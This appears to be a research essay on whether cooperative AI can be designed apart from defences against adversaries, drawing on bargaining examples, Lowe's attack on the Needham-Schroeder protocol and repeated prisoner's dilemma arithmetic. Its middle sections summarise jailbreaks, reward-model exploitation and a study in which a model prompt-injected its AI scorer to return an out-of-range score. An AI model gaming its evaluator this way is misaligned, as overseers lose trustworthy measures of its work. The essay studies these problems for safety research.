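# Can cooperative AI be designed separately from defences against adversaries?

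## The two lines of research and the case for keeping them apart

Cooperative AI is research on helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. It includes bargaining between software agents, promises that others can rely on, and rules that a whole population of drivers or traders would be better off following. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended when someone deliberately chooses inputs or actions to make it fail. Researchers look for such attacks and try to build systems that withstand them. A developer who needs both might build the cooperative part first and have specialists add protection afterwards. This is convenient, but it goes wrong if the threat of attack changes how the cooperative part should have been designed.

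Suppose a person selling a used bicycle and a person buying it each leave the deal to an AI assistant. The seller would take anything above $200 and the buyer would pay up to $300. Each assistant reports its owner's limit, and if the limits leave room for a deal, they set the price halfway between them. If both report honestly, the price is $250 and each owner gains $50. If the buyer's assistant lies and reports a limit of $210, the price falls to $205, and the buyer gains $95 while the seller gains $5. But if the seller's assistant expects the lie and reports $290, the limits no longer overlap, and the two owners miss a sale worth $100 to them in total.

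The splitting rule makes a good-faith assumption, which means it relies on participants to follow the rules and report truthfully without checking that they do. A security engineer would start with a threat model, a statement of who might attack a system, what they can do and what they want. In the bicycle sale, the attacker is the other party's assistant, which can misreport one number to get a better price. The engineer might therefore prefer a rule under which the assistants take a fixed price of $250 from a public listing and can only accept or refuse it, so that lying about limits gains nothing. But a fixed price can also block a sale between honest people. A buyer whose limit is $240 would have to refuse, though the seller would have taken $200 and the splitting rule would have closed the deal at $220.

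So the better rule may depend on whether some participants lie. Separability is the claim that the cooperative design that is best among honest participants is still best once hostile participants, and defences against them, are added. Let W(c, s, q) be the welfare of the honest participants under cooperative design c and defence s, when a share q of all participants is hostile. Cooperative researchers working alone pick the c that makes W largest when q is zero and there is no defence. Separability holds if that same c, paired with the best defence available for it, still gives the largest W when q is above zero. A defence that exposed false reports would keep the splitting rule best, but nobody can easily check what a stranger would really have paid. Later sections apply the separability test to bargaining, networks, online communities and teams of AI agents.

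### Likely events and chosen events

Researchers who train cooperative agents usually judge them by average results over the partners and situations they expect, while robustness researchers judge a system by the worst result an opponent can cause. If L(d, x) is the loss when design d meets input x, and p(x) is how often x occurs in ordinary use, the average-case rule is to choose the design that minimises the sum of p(x) · L(d, x) over all inputs. The worst-case rule is to choose the design that minimises the maximum of L(d, x) over the inputs an attacker can choose under the threat model. The frequencies p(x) don't appear in the worst-case rule because the attacker decides which inputs occur.

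The gap is clearest with rare faults. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out that an attacker who controls the trigger can cause a failure every time, even if chance triggers it only once in a million uses. In a service with ten million uses a day, ordinary use would set off such a fault about ten times a day. An attacker who sent the trigger a thousand times would cause a thousand failures with 0.01% of the traffic. If engineers closed half of the equally likely routes to the fault, accidental failures would drop to five a day, but the attacker could still cause a thousand through any one route left open.

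This changes what counts as evidence. Accident rates stay fairly stable, so a large enough record of past failures can be used to forecast future ones, except for rare surprises. Attackers adapt to the defence, so a record of last year's attacks is much less useful for forecasting. Qi and colleagues add that security researchers therefore judge more harshly, and that one successful attack can discredit a whole defence, whereas a safety engineer would ask how much harm the measure had prevented on balance.

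Defending a system against attack can also make it perform worse in ordinary use. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI cite a defence that cut an image classifier's accuracy on untampered photographs of faces from 99.43% to 94%. Where such a trade-off exists, the best classifier for honest users is different from the best one under attack.

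Defences can sometimes be added without changing the cooperative part of a system. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, give an example from communications. Alice computes a short number from her message, called a checksum, and sends both to Bob. Bob repeats the calculation, and a mismatch tells him that noise on the line has altered something. Eve, who wants to alter the message on purpose, can compute a new checksum for her own version. To protect against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, a number she computes from the message and a secret key that only she and Bob hold. Lin and colleagues use the example to show that chance and malice require different tools, and it does. It is also a very favourable case for separability, because the code is sent alongside the message and Alice can write whatever she would have written anyway. However, she and Bob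 must have shared a secret beforehand.

### How institutions drew the line

Older industries separated accidents from attacks long before AI researchers did. In nuclear power, Qi and colleagues note, negotiators handled safety (preventing accidents) apart from security (stopping people who mean harm), and each developed its own laws and channels for sharing information. Aviation likewise handles aircraft standards and operating procedures separately from passenger screening, cockpit doors and air police. The separation helped American officials, who could often share nuclear safety techniques with other countries when they could not share security techniques, because describing a defence also reveals its weak points. Negotiators also had to choose their words carefully in those talks, because Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both safety and security.

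It also left gaps. The US Food and Drug Administration already had risk-management rules for medical devices, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance telling manufacturers to consider cybersecurity as well. Congress followed with legislation in 2022. In 2023 the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested that its safety and security communities would gain from working together more.

American funding for AI research shows the same division. DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The programme manager, Hava Siegelmann, complained that the field had "rushed ahead, paying little attention to vulnerabilities". The standard example was a stop sign with small visual alterations, which a person reads correctly but a self-driving car's software mistakes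 for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Defences at the time worked against the attacks they were designed for but failed against others, and DARPA wanted defences that would work against broad classes of attack.

Four years later, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) called for proposals in the other line of research. Its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme (2023), a partnership with the funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, offered $20 million for work on systems that stay safe under extreme events and unfamiliar conditions. NSF wanted evidence from "realistic (yet appropriately pessimistic)" environments and required every applicant to name the environmental assumptions behind any safety claim. But the programme description's list of exclusions ends by stating that "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries is not in scope".

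The two programmes are only limited evidence for keeping the research separate. They show that serious funders found the distinction between accidents and attacks clear enough to write into a contract, but neither programme was about cooperation. NSF also funds security work elsewhere, including an award, *Security Foundations of Safe Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, for hardening self-driving vehicles against attacks on their learning process. The labels are inconsistent too, since NSF counts "robustness" among its notions of safety and DARPA called deception an "acute safety challenge". Cooperative AI has to deal with both accidents and attacks. A sale between two assistants can fail because they misunderstand each other or because one deliberately lies about its reserve price.

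### From the 2020 agenda to multi-agent security

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, mostly at the AI company DeepMind, gave cooperative AI its name and scope. It sorts the abilities that cooperation needs into understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions such as norms, contracts and voting rules. It also lists existing strands of research towards beneficial AI, including robustness, and proposes adding cooperation as a separate strand.

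They define cooperative AI as taking the basic preferences of agents as given. Alignment, which means getting an AI system to want what its users intend, falls largely outside this definition, and methods for controlling a system that is not aligned are not a main concern either. They also favoured studying mixed-motive settings, where the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict, over zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. They supported this choice with a citation count based on a rough keyword measure. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) papers, roughly 10–15% of the citations of multi-agent work were to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers.

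Dafoe and colleagues discuss deception, broken promises, reputation systems and mechanism design, the branch of economics that tries to write rules under which telling the truth is each party's best policy. They also warn that some abilities useful for cooperation are equally useful for coercion. But the troublemaker they mostly consider is self-interested, someone who would cheat on a deal but would still prefer a deal to no deal. An agent that wants only to do damage offers no joint gain to look for, so research with this scope tends to leave it to others. Researchers who set aside zero-sum games, which are rare in real life, also lose a setting where worst-case guarantees are easy to obtain. In two-player zero-sum games, the strategy that minimises the maximum loss is also the equilibrium, and a computer can find it efficiently.

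By February 2025, research on cooperative AI again included security. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) described three ways for groups of AI agents to fail: agents with the same goal miscoordinate, agents with different goals fall into conflict, or agents collude when they ought to compete. They listed seven risk factors that underlie these failures, including private information, commitment problems and "multi-agent security". They criticised developers for assuming a malicious human user when testing a model against attack, and knew of no leading model whose security tests went beyond the single system. They asked for tests of whether cooperation among agents survives when some of the agents are malicious.

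Three months later, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) published *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a research agenda that grew out of a 2023 workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. They describe the existing research as fragmented. Cryptographers have long had methods for computing jointly with people they do not trust, but did not design them for agents that talk in ordinary language. AI security specialists mostly study one model at a time, and game theorists, network scientists and economists each address part of the problem. They argue that individually safe agents can form unsafe systems, and that designers should build security constraints into agents from the outset rather than add protections once a system is in wide use.

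Several people worked on more than one of the three documents: Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Kate Larson on those from 2020 and February 2025, and Christian Schroeder de Witt and Chandler Smith on both of those from 2025. So at least some cooperation researchers had come to see security as part of their own work, which makes it hard to describe the two fields as unconnected.

The size of the gap is less clear. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues base their description of fragmentation on their reading of the literature, not on a count. The count by Dafoe and colleagues compares attention to different kinds of game, and a paper on chess is not a paper on security. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) comes closest to a proper measurement, but it measures the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship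 across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations joined authors on the same side, and that about 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the links between sides. They describe AI security as a relative of safety, so a split between cooperative and adversarial research would probably lie mostly within one side, where their method could not detect it. Even the divide they measured is less stark than the 83.1% figure suggests, since 51% of authors with two or more papers had work that matched keywords from both sides.

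### What speaks for dividing the work

The most obvious reason to separate the two lines of research is that they require different skills. Estimating how often and how badly a system will harm its users requires knowledge of those users and their circumstances. Breaking a system requires a habit of inventing attacks, which most designers lack and have little time to acquire. Lin and colleagues think that blurred boundaries dilute research and misdirect policy, and they want funders to be able to target one kind of risk or the other.

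Practical routines also differ. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site that does not represent the organisation's official view, looks at how failures are reported. Someone who learns of an accident should generally tell others. Someone who learns of a weakness that few attackers know about may do better to keep quiet until the maker has repaired it. A single reporting form serves both purposes badly, and a security team that demands full attack documentation for a robotics accident obscures the facts that matter. The post concludes that the cultural divide between the communities reflects "genuine needs". It still proposes adding security fields to a common form, or at least setting up a clear route for passing cases from one team to the other, since it is often unclear at first whether an accident has also revealed a weakness.

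Another reason to keep the two lines of research apart is tractability. NSF observed that proving a learning system safe on every possible input may be impossible, and a field that waited for such proofs would produce nothing. Restricting the inputs to plausible ones leaves a problem that is still hard but no longer hopeless. Cooperation researchers can make a similar argument. Two agents with identical goals may still fail to coordinate, and it seems reasonable to find out why before adding a third agent that tries to sabotage them.

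Robustness research also benefits from isolation. Qi and colleagues discuss a dispute about jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a chatbot to ignore its guardrails, the trained refusals and filters that stop it from giving harmful help. Critics objected that jailbreaks hardly mattered because the bomb-making advice they could extract from the chatbots of the time was naive and impractical. A security researcher can reply that a guardrail's failure is worth studying whatever information it was meant to withhold. Researchers can then treat attack and defence as a self-contained problem without settling how dangerous today's chatbots are, and what they learn will be ready when more dangerous models need guardrails. This seems right to the extent that the lessons carry over from weak models to strong ones.

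The most persuasive argument is that protections can be useful even when attackers can defeat them. Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests does not stop a determined jailbreaker, but it greatly reduces the harm that ordinary people encounter by accident. A hidden watermark still labels AI-generated text if nobody tries to remove it, even though a determined person may be able to. Qi and colleagues cite work on image classifiers in which a defence that attackers had already beaten still made the classifier better at handling everyday blur and noise. Judging these protections only by the worst case would mean discarding them, and more people would be harmed.

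All of this supports having different people work on cooperation and on defence, but it doesn't show that the two can be designed separately and then fitted together. Even if a protection that adversaries can beat is still worth having, it may not be the design one would choose with adversaries in mind. A watermark is useful among honest users, for example, but if forgers are expected, it might be better to sign authentic material and leave the rest unmarked.

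### Adversaries inside the design

FAR.AI's researchers argue against the division even in the case where it looks safest, when nobody is malicious. In 2023 they challenged an assumption they found common among safety researchers, that AI systems would become robust on their own as they became more capable. They argued that most plans for aligning a powerful AI system use other AI systems as helpers. A typical helper is a reward model, which developers train on human ratings and then use to score the main system's answers. Training pushes the main system towards whatever scores well, including answers that score well because the reward model is mistaken. Without anyone intending it, this search for high scores finds the reward model's weak spots in the same way that an attacker's search would, so the worst-case problem arises even in a system designed without adversaries in mind.

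They had evidence that these weak spots exist. Reward models for language gave high scores to gibberish, and developers had to add a penalty that kept the main model close to its original behaviour. In the board game Go, members of the same group had trained an opponent against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human. The opponent was trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, yet it beat a superhuman version of the program in 97% of games. A later version of the opponent won 76% of games even when KataGo searched ten million positions, thousands of times more than it needs for superhuman play. Go is zero-sum, so KataGo had been trained specifically to resist opponents, and an assistant trained to be agreeable has presumably had less training of that kind.

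In a small later demonstration, Hammond and colleagues trained a language model on 120 invented documents that mentioned prompt injection, which is text placed in material an AI model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. They then asked the model for film reviews that would earn the highest possible score. When they told it that another language model would do the scoring, it tried an injection in 4% of cases, and it got the scorer to return 1,000 on a scale that ended at 10. When they told it that humans would score the reviews, it never tried. The models were small and are now old, and the trained model had learned about the technique from the documents, so the 4% can't be used to estimate how often current systems would do this. The experiment does show that a model attacked the model scoring its work without being instructed to.

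The most direct evidence on separability comes from FAR.AI's researchers, who gave subjective ratings of the risk of exploitation in various alignment plans. They rated the risk high for training against a reward model and low to medium for imitation learning, in which the main system copies human demonstrations and gains little by fooling anyone. But they note that imitation tops out at about human performance. A developer whose helper models are trustworthy would therefore prefer the reward model, while one whose helpers are exploitable might well prefer imitation. So the ranking of designs depends on how robust a component is, which could not happen if the two problems were separable. In line with this, the researchers were more hopeful about alignment methods that tolerate faulty helpers than about hardening the helpers, where a decade of effort had brought modest progress.

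The argument has limits. Dafoe and colleagues do not count alignment as cooperative AI, though any cooperative scheme in which one model judges another's honesty has the same problem. FAR.AI's researchers also accept that a main system which is aligned but exploitable is not necessarily dangerous. They give an example from cryptography that supports specialisation. For decades codebreakers kept pace with codemakers, and the Data Encryption Standard of 1975 was broken in 1999, but its 2001 successor has withstood attack since. If robustness researchers could supply a component like that, cooperative designers could use it without knowing how it works, much as Alice uses her authentication code.

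Isolation can harm the attack specialists as well. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* observed that researchers often measured robustness in simplistic ways that might have no relevance to security. *How (not) to hack AI?*, a 2025 ICML workshop talk, similarly complained that elaborate optimisation methods for finding the worst possible input had taken up a disproportionate part of the literature on language models, with little thought about whether the resulting jailbreaks mattered to anyone's safety. Researchers had mostly ignored a very common kind of attacker, the person who attacks a model over several turns of conversation. Early studies of hijacked AI agents tended to assume threat models that did not fit how people use agents.

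This complaint is in tension with the idea of the self-contained game. A guardrail can be worth studying for its own sake, but somebody has to decide which attacks count, and the people who built the system for its honest users are often best placed to do so. In the bicycle sale, the likely cheat is a buyer's assistant that haggles plausibly for twenty messages without admitting that its owner would pay $300. A specialist who tests the seller's assistant only with strings of optimised gibberish will not learn how it handles that kind of deception.

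## A login protocol that was sound only among honest members

Alice's authentication code works only if she and Bob already share a secret. Most pairs of users on a large network have never met, so they first need a way to establish each other's identity. Needham and Schroeder (1978) proposed several in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*. One was a login protocol based on public keys. Nobody published an attack on its core for 17 years, and the flaw was fixed by adding one name to one message.

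### The three messages

In public-key encryption, each user has two matching keys. Bob publishes one and keeps the other secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with his public key, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it. The protocol also uses nonces, which are random numbers that a user generates for a single login. If Alice encrypts a new nonce with Bob's public key and the same number comes back, somebody with Bob's secret key must have read her message since she sent it.

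The full protocol has seven messages, but four of them only fetch public keys from a trusted server, and users who already hold each other's keys can skip those. Write {x}KB for x encrypted with Bob's public key, and let Na and Nb be nonces that Alice and Bob make up. The remaining messages are:

1. Alice sends Bob {Na, Alice}KB.
2. Bob sends Alice {Na, Nb}KA.
3. Alice sends Bob {Nb}KB.

Bob learns from message 1 only that someone claiming to be Alice wants to talk, since anyone can use his public key. When Na comes back in message 2, Alice concludes that Bob is there. When Nb comes back in message 3, Bob concludes that Alice is there, because only she could have decrypted message 2. Needham and Schroeder suggested that Alice and Bob could then number their later messages starting from these nonces, so an outsider would not know what number to put on a forged message.

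### What the designers assumed

Needham and Schroeder assumed that an intruder had a computer on every communication path and could copy, alter and replay messages or invent new ones. They thought no milder assumption was safe. They trusted the users much more, offering their protocols to "principals that choose to communicate securely", where a principal is any person or program with an identity on the network. Two decades later, in *Keynote Address*, Needham (2000) said they had assumed that the people were honest, the programs were correct and everything around them was "thoroughly wicked".

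Needham and Schroeder did give some thought to disreputable members. A large network would have many servers authenticating different groups of users, and one might be "shoddy". They wanted its failings not to affect anyone else's communications, and they expected outsiders to be wary of its users.

They also presented the protocols as examples, not finished engineering. The paper ends with a warning that such protocols are prone to "extremely subtle errors that are unlikely to be detected in normal operation" and a request for ways to verify them.

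### A proof about trustworthy parties

Needham later helped to develop such a method in *A Logic of Authentication* (Burrows, Abadi and Needham, 1989), which sets out rules for what each party may believe as messages arrive. Suppose Bob believes that only he and Alice know a secret. If he receives an encrypted message that contains the secret, and he did not send it himself, he may conclude that Alice did. If the message also contains something he knows to be new, he may conclude that she still believes what it says. To analyse a protocol, an analyst translates each message into the statement it is meant to convey, writes down what the parties believe at the start, and applies the rules.

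For the public-key protocol, Burrows and colleagues assumed that each party knows its own keys and the server's public key, trusts the server about other people's keys, and regards its own nonce as new and as a secret shared with its partner. They derived from these assumptions that both parties finish with the right public keys, and that each believes the other accepts its nonce as a shared secret. They also found that Alice and Bob had to assume the server's messages were current, so an intruder could replay an old message containing a key that had since leaked. Timestamps would prevent such replays.

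The analysis did not cover dishonest members. The paper says there was "no attempt to deal with the authentication of an untrustworthy principal". It later adds that none of the protocols it examined tried to deal with malice by one of the principals, who could always give his keys away.

### The dishonest member

Suppose Charlie is a registered user with his own pair of keys, and can also intercept messages on the network. Alice has some ordinary reason to log in to Charlie's machine. Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, showed how Charlie can use her login to pass himself off as Alice to Bob:

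1. Alice sends Charlie {Na, Alice}KC, the normal start of a login with him.
2. Charlie decrypts this, encrypts the contents again with Bob's public key and sends Bob {Na, Alice}KB. Bob sees a login request from Alice.
3. Bob makes up Nb and addresses {Na, Nb}KA to Alice. Charlie intercepts it but cannot read it.
4. Charlie forwards it to Alice unchanged. She is waiting for a reply from Charlie that contains Na, and this one does.
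5. Alice decrypts it and completes her login with Charlie by sending him {Nb}KC.
6. Charlie now knows Nb. He sends Bob {Nb}KB, and Bob accepts him as Alice.

Alice and Bob followed the rules exactly, and Charlie broke no encryption. Alice has the session with Charlie that she wanted, but Bob has been deceived. If Bob is a bank, Charlie can send Bob both nonces with an instruction to move £1,000 from Alice's account to Charlie's.

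The attack depends on a mistake Alice makes in step 5. She assumes that if she sends someone a secret and it comes back with a new one, that person made the new one. She therefore thinks Nb is Charlie's own number and sees no harm in sending it to him. In *Using Rely/Guarantee to Pinpoint Assumptions underlying Security Protocols*, Yatapanage and Jones (2023) include this assumption among their examples of those that protocol designers leave unrecorded.

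The 1989 proof also stops applying here, because it started from Bob's belief that Nb was a secret between him and Alice, and that belief is false after step 5. Burrows and colleagues helped to hide the problem by translating Bob's reply as a statement that Nb is a secret shared by Alice and Bob. The real message contains two numbers and no names. The missing names do no harm when every member is honest.

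Dolev and Yao's (1983) threat model already included someone like Charlie, a saboteur who is a legitimate user of the network and can start a conversation with anyone. Burrows and colleagues cited that work as an example of questions they were leaving aside.

### Whether it was an attack at all

Paulson, who knew Needham, writes in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* (2022) that Needham was "jolly annoyed" by Lowe's result. The 1978 paper had stated its assumptions, and Lowe's attack was impossible under them, so the protocol did what its designers intended. Anderson and Bond say much the same about the 1978 paper's shared-key protocol, whose inventors claimed only that it protected honest insiders from dishonest outsiders.

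This seems right as a defence of the 1989 proof. The proof's conclusions follow from its published premises, although Lowe later called it incorrect. Burrows and colleagues had expressly excluded dishonest members, so anyone who took the proof as a guarantee for a network that included them misread it.

A weaker defence of the protocol is that Alice was careless to deal with Charlie and has no right to expect guarantees. Paulson takes up this argument in *The Inductive Approach to Verifying Cryptographic Protocols* (2021), an analysis using a program that checks proofs. He found that Alice's guarantees were adequate but Bob's were not, because they depended on Alice being careful about whom she talked to, as well as honest. The attack also works if Alice talks to an honest member whose secret key someone has stolen.

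So the wariness that Needham and Schroeder expected of people would not have protected Bob. Even if he refused to deal with any user of a shoddy server, Charlie could still fool him because Alice was willing to deal with Charlie. That weakness might have been tolerable in a laboratory where everyone knew everyone else, but a bank cannot vet everyone its customers talk to.

### One added name

Lowe fixed the protocol by adding Bob's name to message 2, which becomes {Na, Nb, Bob}KA. When Charlie forwards this message in step 4, Alice expects Charlie's name, finds Bob's and stops. Charlie cannot change the name because he cannot decrypt the message. Lowe noted that the change followed a principle Martín Abadi and Needham himself had published the year before, that a message should name any party whose identity matters to the message's meaning.

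In 1995 Lowe could only conjecture that the new version was safe. *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (1996) describes how he checked the protocol with FDR, a model checker, which is a program that searches the sequences of events a system allows for one that breaks a given rule. He modelled Alice, Bob and the intruder as small processes. The intruder was a registered user who could intercept messages, decrypt those encrypted with his own public key, replay the rest, and build new ones from any nonces he had learned. The rule was that Bob may complete a login with Alice only if Alice has started one with Bob. FDR found a sequence of eight events after which Bob could complete a login with Alice although she had only started a login with the intruder. With the name added, FDR found no violation.

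That search covered one Alice, one Bob and one login each. Lowe then proved by hand that an attack on a system of any size would imply an attack on this small one. Once someone had included the dishonest member in the model, the computer tests typically took less than two minutes, so the 17-year delay had little to do with the difficulty of the search.

In the new proof, Lowe assumed that an intruder could not guess keys or cut an encrypted message into usable pieces, though he pointed out that one common way of encrypting long messages does allow such cutting. He also considered the protocol running alone, so his proof may not hold when the protocol is combined with other systems. *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks* (Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner, 2008) later removed some of the idealisation by proving the repaired protocol secure when it uses real encryption. The added name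 does not make Charlie trustworthy, however. Yatapanage and Jones observe that a dishonest partner can always pass on what he legitimately receives, so even the repaired protocol cannot guarantee that only the two partners will ever know the nonces.

### Why the repair was cheap

Strictly speaking, the protocol fails the separability test. Among honest members, the original and repaired versions do the same job with the same number of messages, and the original is a few bytes shorter, so a designer who thinks only of honest members has no reason to include Bob's name in message 2. Successful logins between honest people would never reveal that it was missing. But the original was easy to correct once Lowe had found the flaw, and the added name doesn't hinder honest members. In the bicycle sale, by contrast, the fixed price that made lying pointless also blocked some honest sales.

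One reason is that the check uses facts the parties already have. Bob knows his own name and Alice knows whom she called, so they can compare the two without a new secret or a referee. Nobody can check the bicycle buyer's limit that way, so adding a field for it would only give the buyer another chance to lie.

The repair was also small because Needham and Schroeder had expected an intruder on every line. They had already encrypted message 2, so Charlie could not alter a name placed inside it, as he could have in an unencrypted message. Designers who had trusted the network as well as its members had much more to rebuild, and some of those repairs took decades.

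Needham and Schroeder knew the technique and used it in their protocol for shared keys. The server's reply to Alice includes the name of the person she asked for, and they explain that without it an intruder could swap the names and connect her to someone else. They had considered attacks on names and defended against those an outsider could carry out. If their threat model had included a dishonest member, they might well have put a name in message 2 too.

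Another way to repair the same flaw would have been difficult to put into practice. In *Trust a Few*, Mittal and Thakkar (2026) computed the weakest assumptions under which various protocols meet their goals. They found that, at least when each role runs once, the original Needham-Schroeder messages suffice if there are limits on who can read or inject messages on particular channels. But a network operator would have to enforce those limits, and Needham and Schroeder had designed the protocol for networks where nobody could.

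The change was also small enough that Paulson's earlier proof scripts mostly still worked when he added the name to his computer-checked model. He could prove Alice's guarantees exactly as before, and the extra field gave him the fact he needed to prove Bob's.

Lowe was revising a protocol that its designers had offered as an example, so he was free to change the message format. In 2005 researchers found a comparable flaw in PKINIT, the public-key extension of the Kerberos login system, which was already in wide use. Mittal and Thakkar recount that a dishonest insider could relay another user's request to the server under his own identity and learn the session keys. The researchers proposed a repair much like Lowe's, tying the user's identity into the server's signed reply. The standard's writers wanted to keep the message format, so they suggested replacing a nonce with a keyed hash of the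 user's request, which works like Alice's authentication code. Either change stops the attack, and a modern verifier can confirm this in seconds, but people had to argue about which keys would have to stay safe under each repair and what everyone running the software would have to provide.

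## Generosity and exploitation in repeated games and bargaining

Adding Bob's name to one message was almost no burden on honest users, because Alice could check it against what she already knew. People who deal with each other repeatedly often have no such check. When a parcel doesn't arrive, the buyer may be unable to tell whether the seller cheated or the post lost it. A buyer who overlooks the loss may keep a good supplier or may go on paying a dishonest one. Game theorists study this problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is simple enough that we can settle the separability test with arithmetic.

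### Tit-for-tat and its tournaments

In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each scores 3, and if both defect, each scores 1. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting scores more in any single round whatever the other player does, but two players who always defect each score 1 a round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile, because each player can respond to what the other did earlier.

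Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two tournaments of this game, inviting people to submit programs and playing them all against each other. The first had 14 entries and the second had 63. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod thought it won because it was never the first to defect, retaliated at once and then forgave.

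Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code running again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the replays and a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won about 31%, so Axelrod might well have announced another winner with different random numbers. Entrants knew how the first tournament had gone, and many wrote programs that would cooperate with tit-for-tat. On average the programs cooperated in 75% of their moves, and only those in the bottom 14% of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. Tit-for-tat's win is therefore weak evidence about how it would do among many hostile players.

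### Mistakes and forgiveness

Axelrod's tournaments had no errors in carrying out moves. If 1% of moves come out wrong instead, one of two tit-for-tat players will eventually defect by accident, and the other will retaliate in the next round. The first then retaliates in turn, and they keep taking turns to defect, averaging 2.5 points each per round. A second mistake may return them to mutual cooperation or lead them into mutual defection. In the long run, if mistaken defections and mistaken cooperation are equally likely, all four combinations of moves are equally common and each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25. Making mistakes rarer doesn't raise this average, because each pattern of play, good or bad, lasts longer. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2015) shows that with unequal error rates the average can lie anywhere between 1 and 3,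 however rare the errors.

When Knight and colleagues added a 1% error rate to Axelrod's second tournament, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65% and tit-for-tat finished behind Borufsen's program, which came tenth. They note that this is a little unfair to the entrants, many of whom would have written more forgiving programs if the rules had mentioned mistakes.

Generous tit-for-tat is one such program. It always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates with probability f after the other player defects. If f is one third, an accidental defection and the retaliation that follows last three rounds on average. In each of those rounds, the pair scores 5 in total instead of 6. If each player makes a mistake in 1% of its moves, each averages about 2.97 points per round.

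More forgiveness would end quarrels sooner, but it would also make cheating pay. The game theorist Molander worked out where to stop, and Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found the same answer independently in 1992. Write T for the score from defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector. The forgiveness rate is then

f = min{ (2R − S − T)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P) }.

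Each term keeps one way of cheating from being profitable. A player who defects once and then returns to cooperating gains T − R = 2 in the first round. In the next round, the other player retaliates with probability 1 − f, in which case she loses R − S = 3. She gains nothing overall as long as 3(1 − f) is at least 2, so f can be at most one third. A player who defects every time averages P + f(T − P), or 1 + 4f, which stays at or below R = 3 as long as f is at most one half. The rate for these payoffs is the smaller limit, one third.

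### The separability test

Against a hostile player who defects in every round, the generous player cooperates a third of the time and scores nothing in those rounds, so it averages 0.67 while the defector averages 2.33. Strict tit-for-tat loses only the first round, and both sides average about 1. The table includes a player who always cooperates, which is the same as setting f to 1.

| Strategy | Score with its own kind, 1% mistakes | Score against a constant defector | What the defector scores |
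|---|---|---|---|
| Strict tit-for-tat | 2.25 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Generous, f = 1/3 | 2.97 | about 0.67 | about 2.33 |
| Always cooperates | 2.99 | about 0 | about 5 |

Suppose a player meets its own kind with probability 1 − x and constant defectors with probability x. Rounding 2.97 up to 3, the generous player averages 3(1 − x) + 0.67x and the strict one 2.25(1 − x) + x. The two averages are equal when x is 9/13, or about 0.69. Of these two strategies, the generous one is better for honest players when there are no defectors, and it remains better until about 69% of encounters are with defectors.

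But a designer who thought only about honest players wouldn't choose either strict or generous tit-for-tat. Always cooperating scores slightly more, since each mistake then affects only one round. That lead disappears once defectors make up about 3% of encounters. A generous player that forgives a fraction f of defections averages roughly 3 − e/f with its own kind, where e is the rate of mistakes, and 1 − f against a defector. If a fraction x of encounters are with defectors, its overall average is highest when f is about the square root of e(1 − x)/x. With a 1% mistake rate, the best player forgives nearly all defections when 1% of encounters are hostile, 30% when a tenth are and 10% when half are. Even at x = 0.69, where strict and generous tit-for-tat tie at about 1.38, a player that forgave 7% of defections would average about 1.53.

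Strictly speaking, then, cooperation can't be designed separately from defences once even a small share of encounters is hostile. The loss from always cooperating is small at first. When a tenth of encounters are hostile, always cooperating averages 2.69, compared with 2.74 for the best setting. When half are hostile, the averages are 1.50 and 1.90. The cooperative designer can use the same kind of program in every case, but needs the share of hostile encounters from the threat model to set it.

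These figures assume very long games, equal error rates, and a fixed share of defectors whom nobody can recognise or avoid. They also assume an unsophisticated adversary. The one-third limit was derived for a greedy partner, who can't average more than 3 a round and so has no reason to defect. A partner who wants to do harm may accept a lower payoff. If he defects constantly against the generous player, he reduces his own payoff by 0.67 a round and his victim's by 2.33. Against a strict player, he must give up 2 a round to inflict a loss of 2.

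The test also leaves out what defectors earn, which matters if people copy whoever is doing well. When a tenth of encounters are hostile, generous players average 2.74 and defectors about 2.2. Strict players average only about 2.13, but the defectors among them earn only 1, so strict players' lead over defectors is about twice as large. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (2018) similarly reports that strict tit-for-tat gives a group facing a single defector its largest advantage, provided that events in one game don't affect how people play in another.

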